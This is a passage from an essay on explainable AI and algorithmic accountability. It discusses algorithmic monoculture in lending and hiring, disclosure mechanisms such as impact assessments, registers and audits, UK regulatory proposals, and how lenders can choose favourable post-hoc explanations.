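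Questions about such effects come mostly from legislators, regulators, researchers, journalists and the public, rather than from applicants or developers. Legislators have to decide which uses of AI to allow, and regulators which to investigate. The others want to know how a system affects the place they live in. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that accounts of explainable AI have left out many of these people, including policy-makers and social scientists. In the paper's example, a hiring model rejects Nora, a competent candidate. Most methods explain the rejection through Nora's own features, such as how long she stayed in a job. They don't cover the choice of training data or the way the system turns a person into numbers. Those choices affect every candidate, so a legislator may care about them more than about Nora's features.

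Even a full account of one model can miss effects that appear only when several organisations use it.

### Five lenders

Suppose a group of people all apply to the same five lenders, and every lender refuses 30% of them. If the lenders decide independently, the share of people refused by all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five use the same score and cut-off, they refuse the same people, so the share is 30%.

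| | Independent decisions | Same score and cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by each lender | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Refusals in total | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| People with at least one offer | 9,976 | 7,000 |
| People refused by all five | 24 | 3,000 |

A single refusal letter would not show the difference, because in either case the lender could truthfully write that the applicant was ten points short and would have got the loan without one missed payment. All of one lender's letters together would still show only 3,000 refusals. To see the difference, an investigator would have to link different lenders' decisions about the same person, and a lender doesn't normally know what its rivals decided.

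Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case in hiring, where all employers use identical systems and criteria, so each candidate gets an interview everywhere or nowhere. It also proposes that organisations' decisions will become more alike even if their systems share only some components. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if the model is accurate overall. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show whether models fail on the same people, because they count each model's errors separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes looking instead at the probability that all the models fail on the same person.

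Real lending falls between the two columns. *Credit Scores* (2024) describes US credit scores as a single, standardised measure of individual risk. It finds that a widely used score performs worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers, so lenders who rely on it make the same errors. In Kenya, *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) finds that some lenders and investors overrode credit scores or gave them partial weight, although digital lenders automated small loans in large numbers.

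### Does a shared model exclude more people?

The five-lender example assumes that more loans are available when lenders decide separately, since 9,976 people get an offer with independent decisions, compared with 7,000 when the lenders share a score. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, identify this kind of assumption as a weakness in the usual case against monoculture. They mostly discuss hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed, but they think that lenders, to a first approximation, also have a fixed amount to lend.

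Suppose the five lenders have enough money for 7,000 loans between them, and each borrower takes only one. Lenders who decide independently would then each have to refuse almost 79% of applicants instead of 30%. If each refuses a share r of applicants, 3,000 people go without a loan when r⁵ = 0.3, which gives r ≈ 0.786. The same number of people would end up without a loan, but they would be different people.

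This is a good objection to the claim that a shared score must exclude more people. It is weaker if lenders can raise more money when they find more good borrowers, and it doesn't apply where the number of opportunities isn't fixed. For example, welfare agencies don't have to accuse a set number of people of fraud, so an error in a shared model could increase the number accused.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available model is extremely biased against some group, sharing one guarantees that some group is shut out, while using a mixture might avoid this. If no model is that biased, a shared model can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance.

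Hedden and Raghavan find objections about information more convincing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing an algorithm can make a group of firms choose worse candidates overall, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own method, because independent judgements together contain more information. A shared model may also stop people from discovering its mistakes. If every lender refuses the same applicants, nobody learns which of them would have repaid. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, decision-makers who pooled what they learned failed more often than separate groups to identify the better of two options.

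Sharing an algorithm also has advantages. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which a common algorithm gives more applicants their first choice and reduces the disadvantage of those who can't submit many applications. Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations also suggest that a shared model built from many separate models can perform at least as well as they do, though building it may be impractical. Since sharing can help or harm in theory, judging its effects in a particular market requires evidence from that market.

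### Evidence from 3.4 million job applicants

The largest relevant study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers using online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who play like the employer's current staff. Based on these models, pymetrics recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

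Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every job had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but Bommasani and colleagues used each job's actual rejection rate and also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than would be expected if the rejections were independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against someone many times.

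The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied for fewer jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The cause of the repeated rejections is less certain. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and separate human recruiters would often reject a weak candidate too. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections did fit the independent pattern. However, those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for one candidate to fail everywhere, whereas real applicants differ much more. The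 study is good evidence that a vendor's models reject the same people repeatedly, but weaker evidence that they do so more than human recruiters would.

### What an impact explanation contains

An applicant could not have learned any of this from an explanation of one rejection. The Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute for data science and AI, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, have published guidance that also covers wider effects. Leslie and Briggs (2021) summarise it in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a workbook about a recruitment tool. One kind of explanation they describe is an "impact explanation", which sets out what an organisation did to consider and monitor a system's effects on individuals and wider society.

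The organisation starts by asking what the project is for and whom it might affect. It returns to these questions during development and use, and records any new effects along with what it did to reduce them. For individuals, the workbook's checklist includes privacy and the ability to make free and informed decisions. For society, it includes social cohesion, equal treatment, the biosphere and future generations.

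An impact explanation has two parts, one about the process and one about the outcome of a particular decision. To explain the process, an employer might describe how it tested the tool and how often it checks rejection rates. To explain the outcome, an employer using pymetrics could have told rejected candidates that the same game results might count in their other applications for 330 days.

A weakness of the guidance is that organisations are meant to reflect on impacts so that they can explain to people that AI "will not harm or impair their wellbeing". An organisation that starts with that conclusion has little reason to look for evidence against it. The explanation is also meant mainly for the person affected, and no single employer knows how often its rivals reject the same candidates.

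### Assessments, registers, audits and research data

Four other kinds of disclosure are better suited to legislators, regulators and the public.

| | What it discloses | Who receives it | Would it reveal the five-lender problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | An organisation's forecast of a system's effects and its plans to limit harm | The organisation, and sometimes a regulator or the public | Only if the lender asks who else uses the score |
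| Public register | Which organisations use which systems, and for what | Anyone | It could show that the lenders share a supplier, but not whom they refuse |
| Independent audit | Measured results, such as approval rates by group | The auditor, and often the public in summary | Not if it covers one lender at a time |
| Researcher access | Detailed records, usually under confidentiality terms | Selected researchers, who publish their findings | Yes, if the records link people across lenders |

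Impact assessments have the advantage of coming early, when an organisation can still choose not to buy a system, but critics object to this timing. In a debate on a proposed UK law, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), an opposition speaker said that requiring a detailed assessment before purchase might be unworkable for pilot projects and could discourage innovation. An early forecast can also become outdated. The first lender to adopt a score might correctly report that refused applicants can go elsewhere, but this stops being true once the other four adopt it. Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) proposes sunset clauses, along with assessments before deployment and periodic audits. Under a sunset clause, permission to use a system expires after a set time, which gives the organisation a reason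 to update its forecast.

The UK has tried to build a public register through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, warned that the standard would be of limited use unless it was compulsory and collected enough detail for people to understand decisions about them. It has since become compulsory in central government. But according to Computer Weekly, a member of the House of Lords complained that only six records had appeared since the launch in 2022, and the government replied that public bodies had completed more. That count is now old, but the consultancy Handley Gill also describes late and missing entries in its evidence to Parliament. There is much less evidence on whether the register changes how organisations use AI than on whether they fill it in. Registers meet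 a basic need, since people can't question a system they don't know exists. According to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*, members of the Lords found it "virtually impossible" to learn where the justice system was using AI without a central register.

Audits measure what a system has done, so they can contradict an organisation's forecast. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. However, Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

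An audit's result also depends on how the auditor groups the data. Across all pymetrics jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the US threshold of 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of jobs had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs. The city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from many employers, which would hide these disparities. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each job separately. That would expose more discrimination, but it still wouldn't count the people whom every employer rejected.

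Only one of the four disclosures, giving researchers the underlying records, has produced such a count. The pymetrics data included an identifier for each applicant, so the researchers could follow one person across employers. They signed confidentiality agreements, but the company couldn't edit or veto their work. Few companies will probably volunteer for this, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage others. They suggest that legislators consider requiring this access for hiring systems, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

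### The UK committee's proposals

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed making several kinds of disclosure compulsory in the UK. The committee of MPs and peers, which took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, concluded that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that its scale and speed mean it can harm a great many people very quickly. Witnesses described systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

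The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that no single body coordinates regulation. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

The committee wants a dedicated AI law with stricter duties for riskier systems. According to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights. One independent body would monitor harm, set transparency requirements and punish violations. Organisations whose systems significantly affect individuals, groups or communities would have to disclose that they use AI and give "a full and comprehensible explanation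 of what it is being used for" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

That explanation is about a system's purpose, so it would be closer to a register entry than to a SHAP chart. On its own it wouldn't reveal the five-lender problem, because each lender could accurately state that it uses a score to assess loans. The proposed regulator might detect the problem if it could require data from all five lenders. Testimony to an inquiry is good evidence that these harms occur, but it doesn't show how common they are, which is another reason to collect such data.

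The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the gaps in UK regulation include the lack of legal powers to access AI models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims.

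### Do organisations owe the public reasons?

One argument for compulsory disclosure is that it prevents harm. Another is that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons, whether or not harm results. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that a state should justify its basic laws by public reason, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept despite their different religions and values. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) applies this idea to automated decisions. Every such system depends on assumptions about what counts as good evidence and what matters morally, and the people affected may not share them. Binns argues that the organisation should therefore justify its system by principles that both sides could accept. A lender couldn't defend the postcode deduction by saying it dislikes the people who live there, but it could argue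 that predicting defaults keeps interest rates down for everyone. Its critics could reply that people shouldn't pay for their neighbours' debts.

Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations to the community as a whole, as well as to the people each decision affects. On this view, power is legitimate only if members of the community can find out whether the right people are exercising it in the right way, and they can't do this if those who govern them use secret or incomprehensible systems. Even if every refused loan applicant were satisfied with the explanation they received, the public could still ask why one score determined who could borrow.

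If customers can go elsewhere, a private lender, unlike a government, can reasonably turn them away for commercial reasons without justifying itself to the public. But when every lender uses the same score, that score works much like a public rule, and the case for giving public reasons is much stronger. How much a lender should explain to the public therefore depends on how many others use the score, which the public may not know without a register or research data.

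Public reason also leaves many disputes open. Reasonable people disagree about whether a college should equalise admission rates across groups or only the chances of admission for applicants who would graduate, and both sides have reasons that others can understand. A legislature or regulator would have to choose. The duty to explain can still require an organisation to disclose which measure it chose and why, so that people know what they are disagreeing about.

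A more practical worry is that hardly anyone will read the explanations. Lazar's argument requires only that competent members of the public be able to check them, and most people would rely on journalists, researchers and campaign groups to do so, as they do for tax law or drug safety. This works only if those groups can get the information, and some of it has to stay confidential because publishing it would expose personal data or help people commit fraud. An independent body could examine the confidential details and publish its conclusions, though the public would then have to trust that body.

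### Is "societal impact" too broad to be useful?

The strongest criticism of societal impact as a purpose is that it covers almost anything. A manager buying recruitment software can't do much with an instruction to consider the biosphere and future generations. This breadth also lets an organisation write about the effects that make it look good and call the result an impact explanation, and it would be hard to show that such a document had failed.

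Societal impact is best studied through specific questions. A useful question specifies an effect, a population, a comparison, and somebody who could act on the answer. For example, "What share of applicants do all five lenders refuse, and how does that compare with independent decisions?" has a clear answer that a regulator could act on, while "What does credit scoring do to society?" is too general to have one. Bommasani and colleagues could study monoculture in hiring because they asked a specific question of this kind.

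This answer is limited because people can only measure effects they have thought of. The postcode deduction might weaken a neighbourhood in ways that no list of questions covered. Broad checklists are useful for prompting people to think of effects they might otherwise overlook, provided they then choose some to measure.

Learning that all five lenders refused 30% of applicants doesn't tell a regulator whether the cause is a shared score, similar training data, or applicants who really couldn't repay. Each cause calls for a different response. Methods for explaining models can help identify the cause, for example by showing that five separately built models all depend heavily on the same input. The regulator would also need linked records of who was refused and, for as many people as possible, whether they repaid.

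## Whether the four purposes are distinct

A regulator who asks why five lenders refuse the same people needs some of the same information as a refused applicant or a developer. All three might want to know, for example, how much postcodes affect lending decisions. Accountability, fairness, technical performance and societal impact could therefore all be the same general purpose of understanding AI systems, in which case one good explanation could serve everybody. If the purposes are distinct, an organisation can explain its system well for one of them and still fail people who need an explanation for another.

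### How others divide the field

*Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* (Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi, 2024) sorts the usual purposes into three categories. Functional purposes, such as debugging a system or keeping it running, belong to developing AI. Social or economic purposes, such as satisfying users, for instance by explaining a robot's apparently awkward behaviour, belong to deploying it. Normative purposes belong to governing it and cover ethical principles and legal requirements, such as giving reasons for refusing a loan so that the applicant can contest the decision.

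*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 100 publications to list 29 things that the people involved with AI systems want from them and that explanations might help to provide. Users such as doctors want systems that are easy to use and that they can trust to the right degree. Developers want to check that a system works as intended and to improve it. People affected by decisions want fair and ethical treatment. Organisations that deploy a system want it to comply with the law and others to accept it, while regulators want trustworthy systems and somebody to hold accountable. Most of the publications did not test their claims that explanations would help.

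The guidance from the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) divides explanations by their content. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes five types besides the impact explanation. They cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data the organisation used, what it did to make the system fair, and what it did to make the system safe and accurate.

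*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) compares laws, proposals and guidelines. Its cases are the US rule that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, guidance for banks on the risks of their models, Colorado legislation on discrimination in insurance, a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, and Idaho legislation on the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial.

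| | Alpsancar and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | ICO | *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Normative | Accountability, responsibility | Responsibility explanation | Liability for AI, pretrial tools |
| Fairness | Normative | Fairness | Fairness explanation | Credit, insurance |
| Technical performance | Functional | Accuracy, performance, debugging | Safety and performance explanation | Guidance for banks |
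| Societal impact | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Impact explanation | Not listed separately |
| Outside the four | Satisfying users | Trust, learning to use a system, scientific insight | Reassurance, changing one's own behaviour | Helping consumers improve their credit |

The lists differ partly because they use different criteria. In Buchholz's terms, the ICO sorts explanations by topic rather than by goal, so the same goal can appear under several types, as "challenging a decision" does under five of the six. Langer and colleagues sort by recipient and goal, and the policy paper sorts by legal instrument.

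*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to matching the four purposes. It describes four groups of people. Builders want to know whether a system works and how to improve it. Affected people want to know whether it treated them fairly and what they could change. Regulators want safe and fair decisions and no harm to society, which combines fairness with societal impact. Professionals who act on a system's recommendations want to know whether to trust those recommendations.

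The four purposes leave out at least two others, trust and learning. Miller points out that a designer who wants trust might care more about whether an explanation persuades people than whether it tells them the true cause. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) gives an example of learning, in which chess commentators ask what the idea is behind a move that a program recommends. They want to play better chess rather than to blame the program or repair it.

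Scientific discovery is a third purpose that the list omits. If an explanation shows that a model detects skin cancer using a feature no doctor had connected with the disease, researchers can test the connection. As Robbins says, the explanation doesn't have to match the model perfectly for this purpose, because it only has to suggest something worth testing. *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, a follow-up to the paper by Alpsancar and colleagues, adds a separate category for generating knowledge.

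People may also want an explanation to help them choose how to deal with a system. One of the five purposes that *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives from legal requirements is to give individuals and businesses some choice and influence over their interactions with a system. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call a similar purpose "consent and control". They add that someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation needs the explanation at that moment, while someone who wants to challenge a decision needs it afterwards.

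### A test of distinctness

The four purposes can be distinct even if they aren't the only ones. Two purposes are distinct if an explanation can serve one fully and fail the other. An explanation serves a purpose fully if it tells the recipient everything about the system and its use that they need to know for that purpose. One example is enough to show that two purposes aren't the same. Showing that neither is part of the other takes two examples, one explanation that serves the first purpose fully but fails the second, and another that does the reverse.

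| Explanation | Serves | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payment in the applicant's file belongs to someone else, and a named manager can correct it | Accountability | Fairness |
| Software cut off drivers' accounts and no employee reviewed the decisions | Accountability | Technical performance |
| Postcodes account for most of the gap in approvals between two groups | Fairness | Technical performance |
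| One lender approves men and women at equal rates, by the same rules | Fairness | Societal impact |
| An X-ray model relies on the type of scanner | Technical performance | Societal impact |
| Five lenders refuse the same 3,000 people because they share a score | Societal impact | Accountability |

Accountability is always for some particular conduct, so the explanation about the applicant's file can fully serve accountability for that one refusal, even though the lender should also answer for how it treats whole groups. A court can decide a case about one refusal once it knows the file was wrong, without learning anything about approval rates. Similarly, the 3,000 people refused everywhere may learn that the lenders share a score without learning whether any of the refusals was a mistake.

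Most of these examples have a counterpart in the other direction. Researchers could publish the sources of a gap between groups at an unnamed lender, which would answer the question about fairness but leave nobody to hold to account. The pymetrics practice of reusing applicants' game results probably helps explain the repeated rejections, but knowing about it doesn't reveal an error in any of the models.

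The contrast between technical performance and accountability is especially clear when only developers see an explanation. If it helps them find and fix a fault, it has served its technical purpose. But as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* points out, one company then supplies the information, judges it and decides what happens next. No outside forum can force a change, and the company has a conflict of interest. US financial regulators partly addressed this problem in 2011 with guidance recommending that banks have independent staff challenge their models, and give those staff enough influence to bring about changes. These staff resemble a forum, although they still work for the bank.

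Different people also need explanations worded differently, and Hind and colleagues designed a method to provide them. For each past loan application, an expert supplies both the decision and a reason, such as "insufficient salary". The software combines the two into a single label, which the model learns to predict for new applications. Applicants get reasons in words they understand, and the company doesn't have to reveal how its model works. However, a developer can't rely on these reasons to find out whether the model is using a misleading cue. The model could predict "refused, insufficient salary" mainly from the applicant's postcode, because past applicants from that postcode often received that label. For the same reason, a court shouldn't accept the label as proof of why the lender refused someone.

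### Four questions about one loan model

The invented loan model deducts two points for every percentage point of the postcode's default rate. People could ask at least four questions about this deduction. Who chose it, and why is it acceptable? How much does it contribute to differences between groups? Does it improve predictions? What happens to a neighbourhood if many lenders do the same?

Suppose the applicants come from two equally large groups. Members of group A earn €45,000 on average, have 0.5 missed payments and live in postcodes with a 2% default rate. In group B the averages are €35,000, 0.5 and 4%. Because the model simply adds its terms together, a group's average score equals the score of someone with its average values, which is 63.5 for group A and 54.5 for group B. The gap divides exactly between the inputs:

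$$\text{gap} = \sum_j w_j\,(\bar{x}_{j,A} - \bar{x}_{j,B})$$

Here w_j is the weight of input j, and the two x̄ terms are that input's averages in groups A and B. The last column of the table repeats the attributions for the refused applicant, who scored 14 points below the average applicant.

| Input | Weight | Group A average | Group B average | Share of the gap | Refused applicant's attribution |
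|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | +5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Postcode default rate (%) | −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | | 63.5 | 54.5 | 9 | −14 |

Missed payments counted against the refused applicant as much as income did, but they contribute nothing to the gap between the groups, because both groups miss payments equally often. Anyone using this applicant's attributions to find the source of the gap would suspect missed payments as much as income. Removing missed payments from the model would leave the gap at nine points.

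The group calculation shows where the gap comes from, which no single applicant's explanation can. It doesn't show whether the lender is treating group B unfairly, because average scores don't reveal how many applicants reach the cut-off of 55, and people would still have to decide whether a lender may count postcodes.

A developer cannot learn from either calculation whether the postcode improves predictions. A postcode may have a high default rate only because its residents have low incomes, which the model already counts. The developer could check the repayment records of borrowers who have the same income and the same number of missed payments but live in different postcodes. The deduction makes the model worse if 3% of them default wherever they live, but it probably helps if 2% default in one postcode and 4% in another. The attributions and the nine-point gap would be the same in both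 cases, because they depend only on the formula and the applicants' details.

Assessing the effect on neighbourhoods requires other information, including other lenders' decisions and what happened to the area afterwards. Nobody can determine by calculation who chose the deduction or why. The four questions concern the same number in the same formula, but each needs different evidence.

### Where the purposes overlap

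A single fault can matter for more than one purpose. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) mentions a system that judged whether moles were cancerous and performed poorly on dark skin. Developers would see this as an error to fix, and patients with dark skin could reasonably call it unfair. Explaining the system's reasons for one judgement would not have exposed the problem, since skin colour wasn't one of them. Measuring accuracy separately for each skin tone would have exposed it, and would serve both technical performance and fairness.

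Unreliable models are rarely fair, because they treat similar people differently for no good reason, but a reliable model can still be unfair. Even if postcodes predict loan defaults very well, applicants can object to losing credit points for their neighbours' debts.

Accountability is often a means to fairness. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, the Senate argued in 1976 that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain themselves. An officer at one lender has similarly argued that the rule forces developers to ask whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on.

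The argument depends on what lenders expect, and doesn't require the notices themselves to reveal discrimination, which they may well not do. One method the rules suggest for choosing reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. In the loan example, this would put income and the missed payment ahead of the postcode, although the postcode accounts for four points of the gap between the groups and missed payments account for none. Experts also disagree about how well the rule works. A lender could therefore give every applicant an accurate account and still treat a group unfairly, so accountability and fairness remain distinct even where one promotes the other.

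Accountability can improve technical performance too. Buijsman argues that when people challenge decisions, an organisation learns about mistakes and can correct them, so its decisions improve over time. The benefit depends on developers finding out why each mistake happened, because if the organisation just reverses the decision, the model will make the same mistake again.

Of the four purposes, societal impact overlaps most with the others because it can include them. Discrimination, unreliable systems and unaccountable companies all affect society. The ICO writes that an impact explanation can reassure people that safety, equity and reliability are core parts of a system. On this broad reading, fairness would be part of societal impact, and an explanation that fully served societal impact would have to cover it. The test still shows that the two differ, since a lender can treat two groups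 equally yet help to shut the same people out of all lending.

The overlap is smaller if societal impact means only the effects that people see when they look beyond single decisions and single organisations. For instance, an account of how much electricity lenders' models use has no bearing on whether the lenders treat applicants fairly. This narrower definition is more useful in practice because the broad one lets organisations choose the effects that make them look good.

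### Values, relations and activities

The four purposes may not be the same kind of thing. Fairness is a value. Accountability is a relation between two parties, although many people value it too. Technical performance is something developers measure and try to improve. Societal impact is a collection of effects, which may be good or bad, so more of it is not necessarily better.

Langer and colleagues distinguish between wanting a system to be fair and wanting to be able to find out whether it is. Explanations contribute mainly to finding out. If a regulator learns from an explanation that a system breaks an ethical rule, the system doesn't become more ethical until somebody changes it. Strictly speaking, then, the purpose of the explanation is to check for unfair treatment. The other three purposes can likewise be stated as things people do with explanations: holding someone to account,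 finding and fixing errors, and judging the effects on society.

Accountability still differs from the other three purposes because, on Bovens's definition, giving an explanation is part of being accountable. An organisation that never explains or justifies its conduct isn't accountable, however well it behaves. A model could be fair, accurate and good for society even if nobody ever explained it, and an explanation is only a way of checking whether it is fair. Langer and colleagues describe a similar link between explanation and autonomy, where a user who better understands a system's recommendation can therefore decide more independently.

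### Should people require explanations at all?

If people want explanations for their practical use, some systems may not need to be explained. In a 2019 paper, Robbins makes three objections to the general principle that AI must be explainable.

One objection is that the principle applies to the wrong thing. Robbins would demand an explanation from his daughter for hitting her brother, but wouldn't mind if she couldn't say why she had suddenly started dancing. The need for an explanation comes from what the child did, so it would make no sense to demand that children be "explicable" in general. In the same way, Robbins thinks that refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a machine does it.

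Another objection is that many uses of AI carry little risk. When software flags a card payment as possible fraud, the customer can simply confirm the payment. Robbins also gives the example of Corti's software for emergency calls, which detects signs of cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators. He says it can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. But it could cause harm if operators stopped listening for signs themselves, a concern he acknowledges in a footnote.

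The third objection is a catch-22. Suppose an explanation reveals that a model refused a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. A person can reject this reasoning only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning.

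The loan model is a counterexample to this. A lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing that one missed payment should count as much as €20,000 of income. Training on past loans can supply that number, and an explanation can help people check that the model doesn't rely on anything unacceptable. Robbins could answer that a lender with a list of acceptable inputs should train an interpretable model on them. That is often good advice, so the loan example supports the use of machine learning more than the use of black boxes.

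Alpsancar and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They agree that not every AI system has to be explainable and that explainability isn't a value in itself. However, they don't think anyone can draw up a fixed list of decisions that need explaining, because the need depends on the people and the setting. A bank customer may not care why one card payment was blocked, but will probably want to know if it happens every week. They see explanations as a means to other ends, so someone who demands one should be able to say when it is ethically obligatory, whom it would help, and for what.

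In the 2025 paper, Robbins makes a narrower but harsher claim, that methods such as LIME and SHAP have no ethical value when people use them to explain single outputs. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous, so the software's reasons for saying so add little. But no test can settle whether someone is the best candidate for a job, so people need to judge the software's reasons. Robbins argues that these methods can't reliably supply those reasons, because the model may use combinations of features that stand in for race and that no human concept captures. People also can't tell whether the explanation is correct, just as someone who knows no German can't judge a translation from it. Robbins therefore recommends avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required.

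Robbins underestimates explanations in two ways. Doctors are unlikely to biopsy a mole the software calls harmless, so they could miss the errors most dangerous to patients. And people can verify a counterfactual by running the model again with the changed input. Robbins is more convincing about discrimination through proxies, which explanations of single decisions often fail to reveal. But his argument hardly applies to technical performance or societal impact, since developers and regulators mostly want to know how a system behaves across many cases.

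Other philosophers defend the ethical value of explanations more directly. *On the ethical and epistemological utility of explicable AI in medicine* (2022) argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy and fairness in medicine, for example in direct contact between patients and doctors.

Buijsman offers a compromise that keeps Robbins's point about decisions. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly enough. Employees assess the other claims without help from the software, so they can explain any rejection themselves, and nobody needs to contest a claim the insurer has paid. This works well for accountability to individual claimants, but the insurer would still have to check whether the software pays some groups' claims more readily than others' and whether it pays claims it shouldn't.

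Brand and Nannini argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that explanations are valuable as more than a means, because explaining AI is part of people's moral duties to one another and helps to sustain a reciprocal relationship between them. This is plausible for accountability, since a lender may owe a refused applicant its reasons even if the applicant can't use them. It is much less plausible for technical performance, where a heatmap has no value if it never helps a developer find an error.

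## Explanations when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

A refused loan applicant usually gets an explanation from the lender that refused them. If the explanation reveals a mistake, the lender may have to reverse the decision, pay compensation or change its model. A developer who runs SHAP on that model wants to know the truth, chooses the method, and can check a surprising result by running more tests, whereas the applicant gets one letter and can't test anything.

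Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. For example, when a bank refuses a loan and the customer wants to contest the decision, the bank has no incentive to offer true insight into its system, since the customer might use it as evidence. The researchers call the developer's situation cooperative because everyone involved wants the most useful explanation, and they say the same of scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis.

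In practice, the interests of the explainer and the recipient are rarely completely opposed. A lender loses profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it also wants to know about some of its errors. But investigating a complaint costs money, and admitting a fault that affected thousands of people could cost far more.

Reputation gives some protection because people trust an adviser whose explanations have proved right before, and the adviser has a reason to keep that trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that this works only if the relationship lasts and people can test the explanations. Someone who applies for one loan, for example, may never deal with the lender again.

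### How much choice the explainer has

A lender can influence an explanation without falsifying anything. In experiments on standard public datasets, Bordt and colleagues found that a provider can get very different explanations by making different reasonable choices.

One choice is which explanation method to use. The researchers trained a model to predict, from 12 facts about a person in the 1994 US census, whether they earned more than $50,000. For one person's prediction, SHAP attributed a large amount to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, attributed the most to capital gains. In many other cases, the methods' results were partly alike. The paper shows charts for individual people but gives no overall rate of serious disagreement.

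Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods measure different things and that their answers therefore don't contradict each other. They consider this the central problem, because if no single explanation is correct, nobody can show that the lender chose the wrong one.

Counterfactuals give the explainer even more room to choose. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A developer might welcome that variety, but it also lets a lender give applicants whichever counterfactual it prefers.

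Someone also has to choose each method's settings. For LIME, these include how many artificial cases to generate and how close they should be to the applicant's case. For SHAP, they include the reference data, meaning the people to compare the applicant with. Even sensible choices can give different answers in the loan model. Suppose the average approved applicant earns €50,000, has 0.2 missed payments and lives in a postcode with a 2.5% default rate, which gives a score of 68. People who only just got a loan earn €35,000 on average, have 0.1 missed payments and live in postcodes with a 5% default rate, which gives a score of 56.5.

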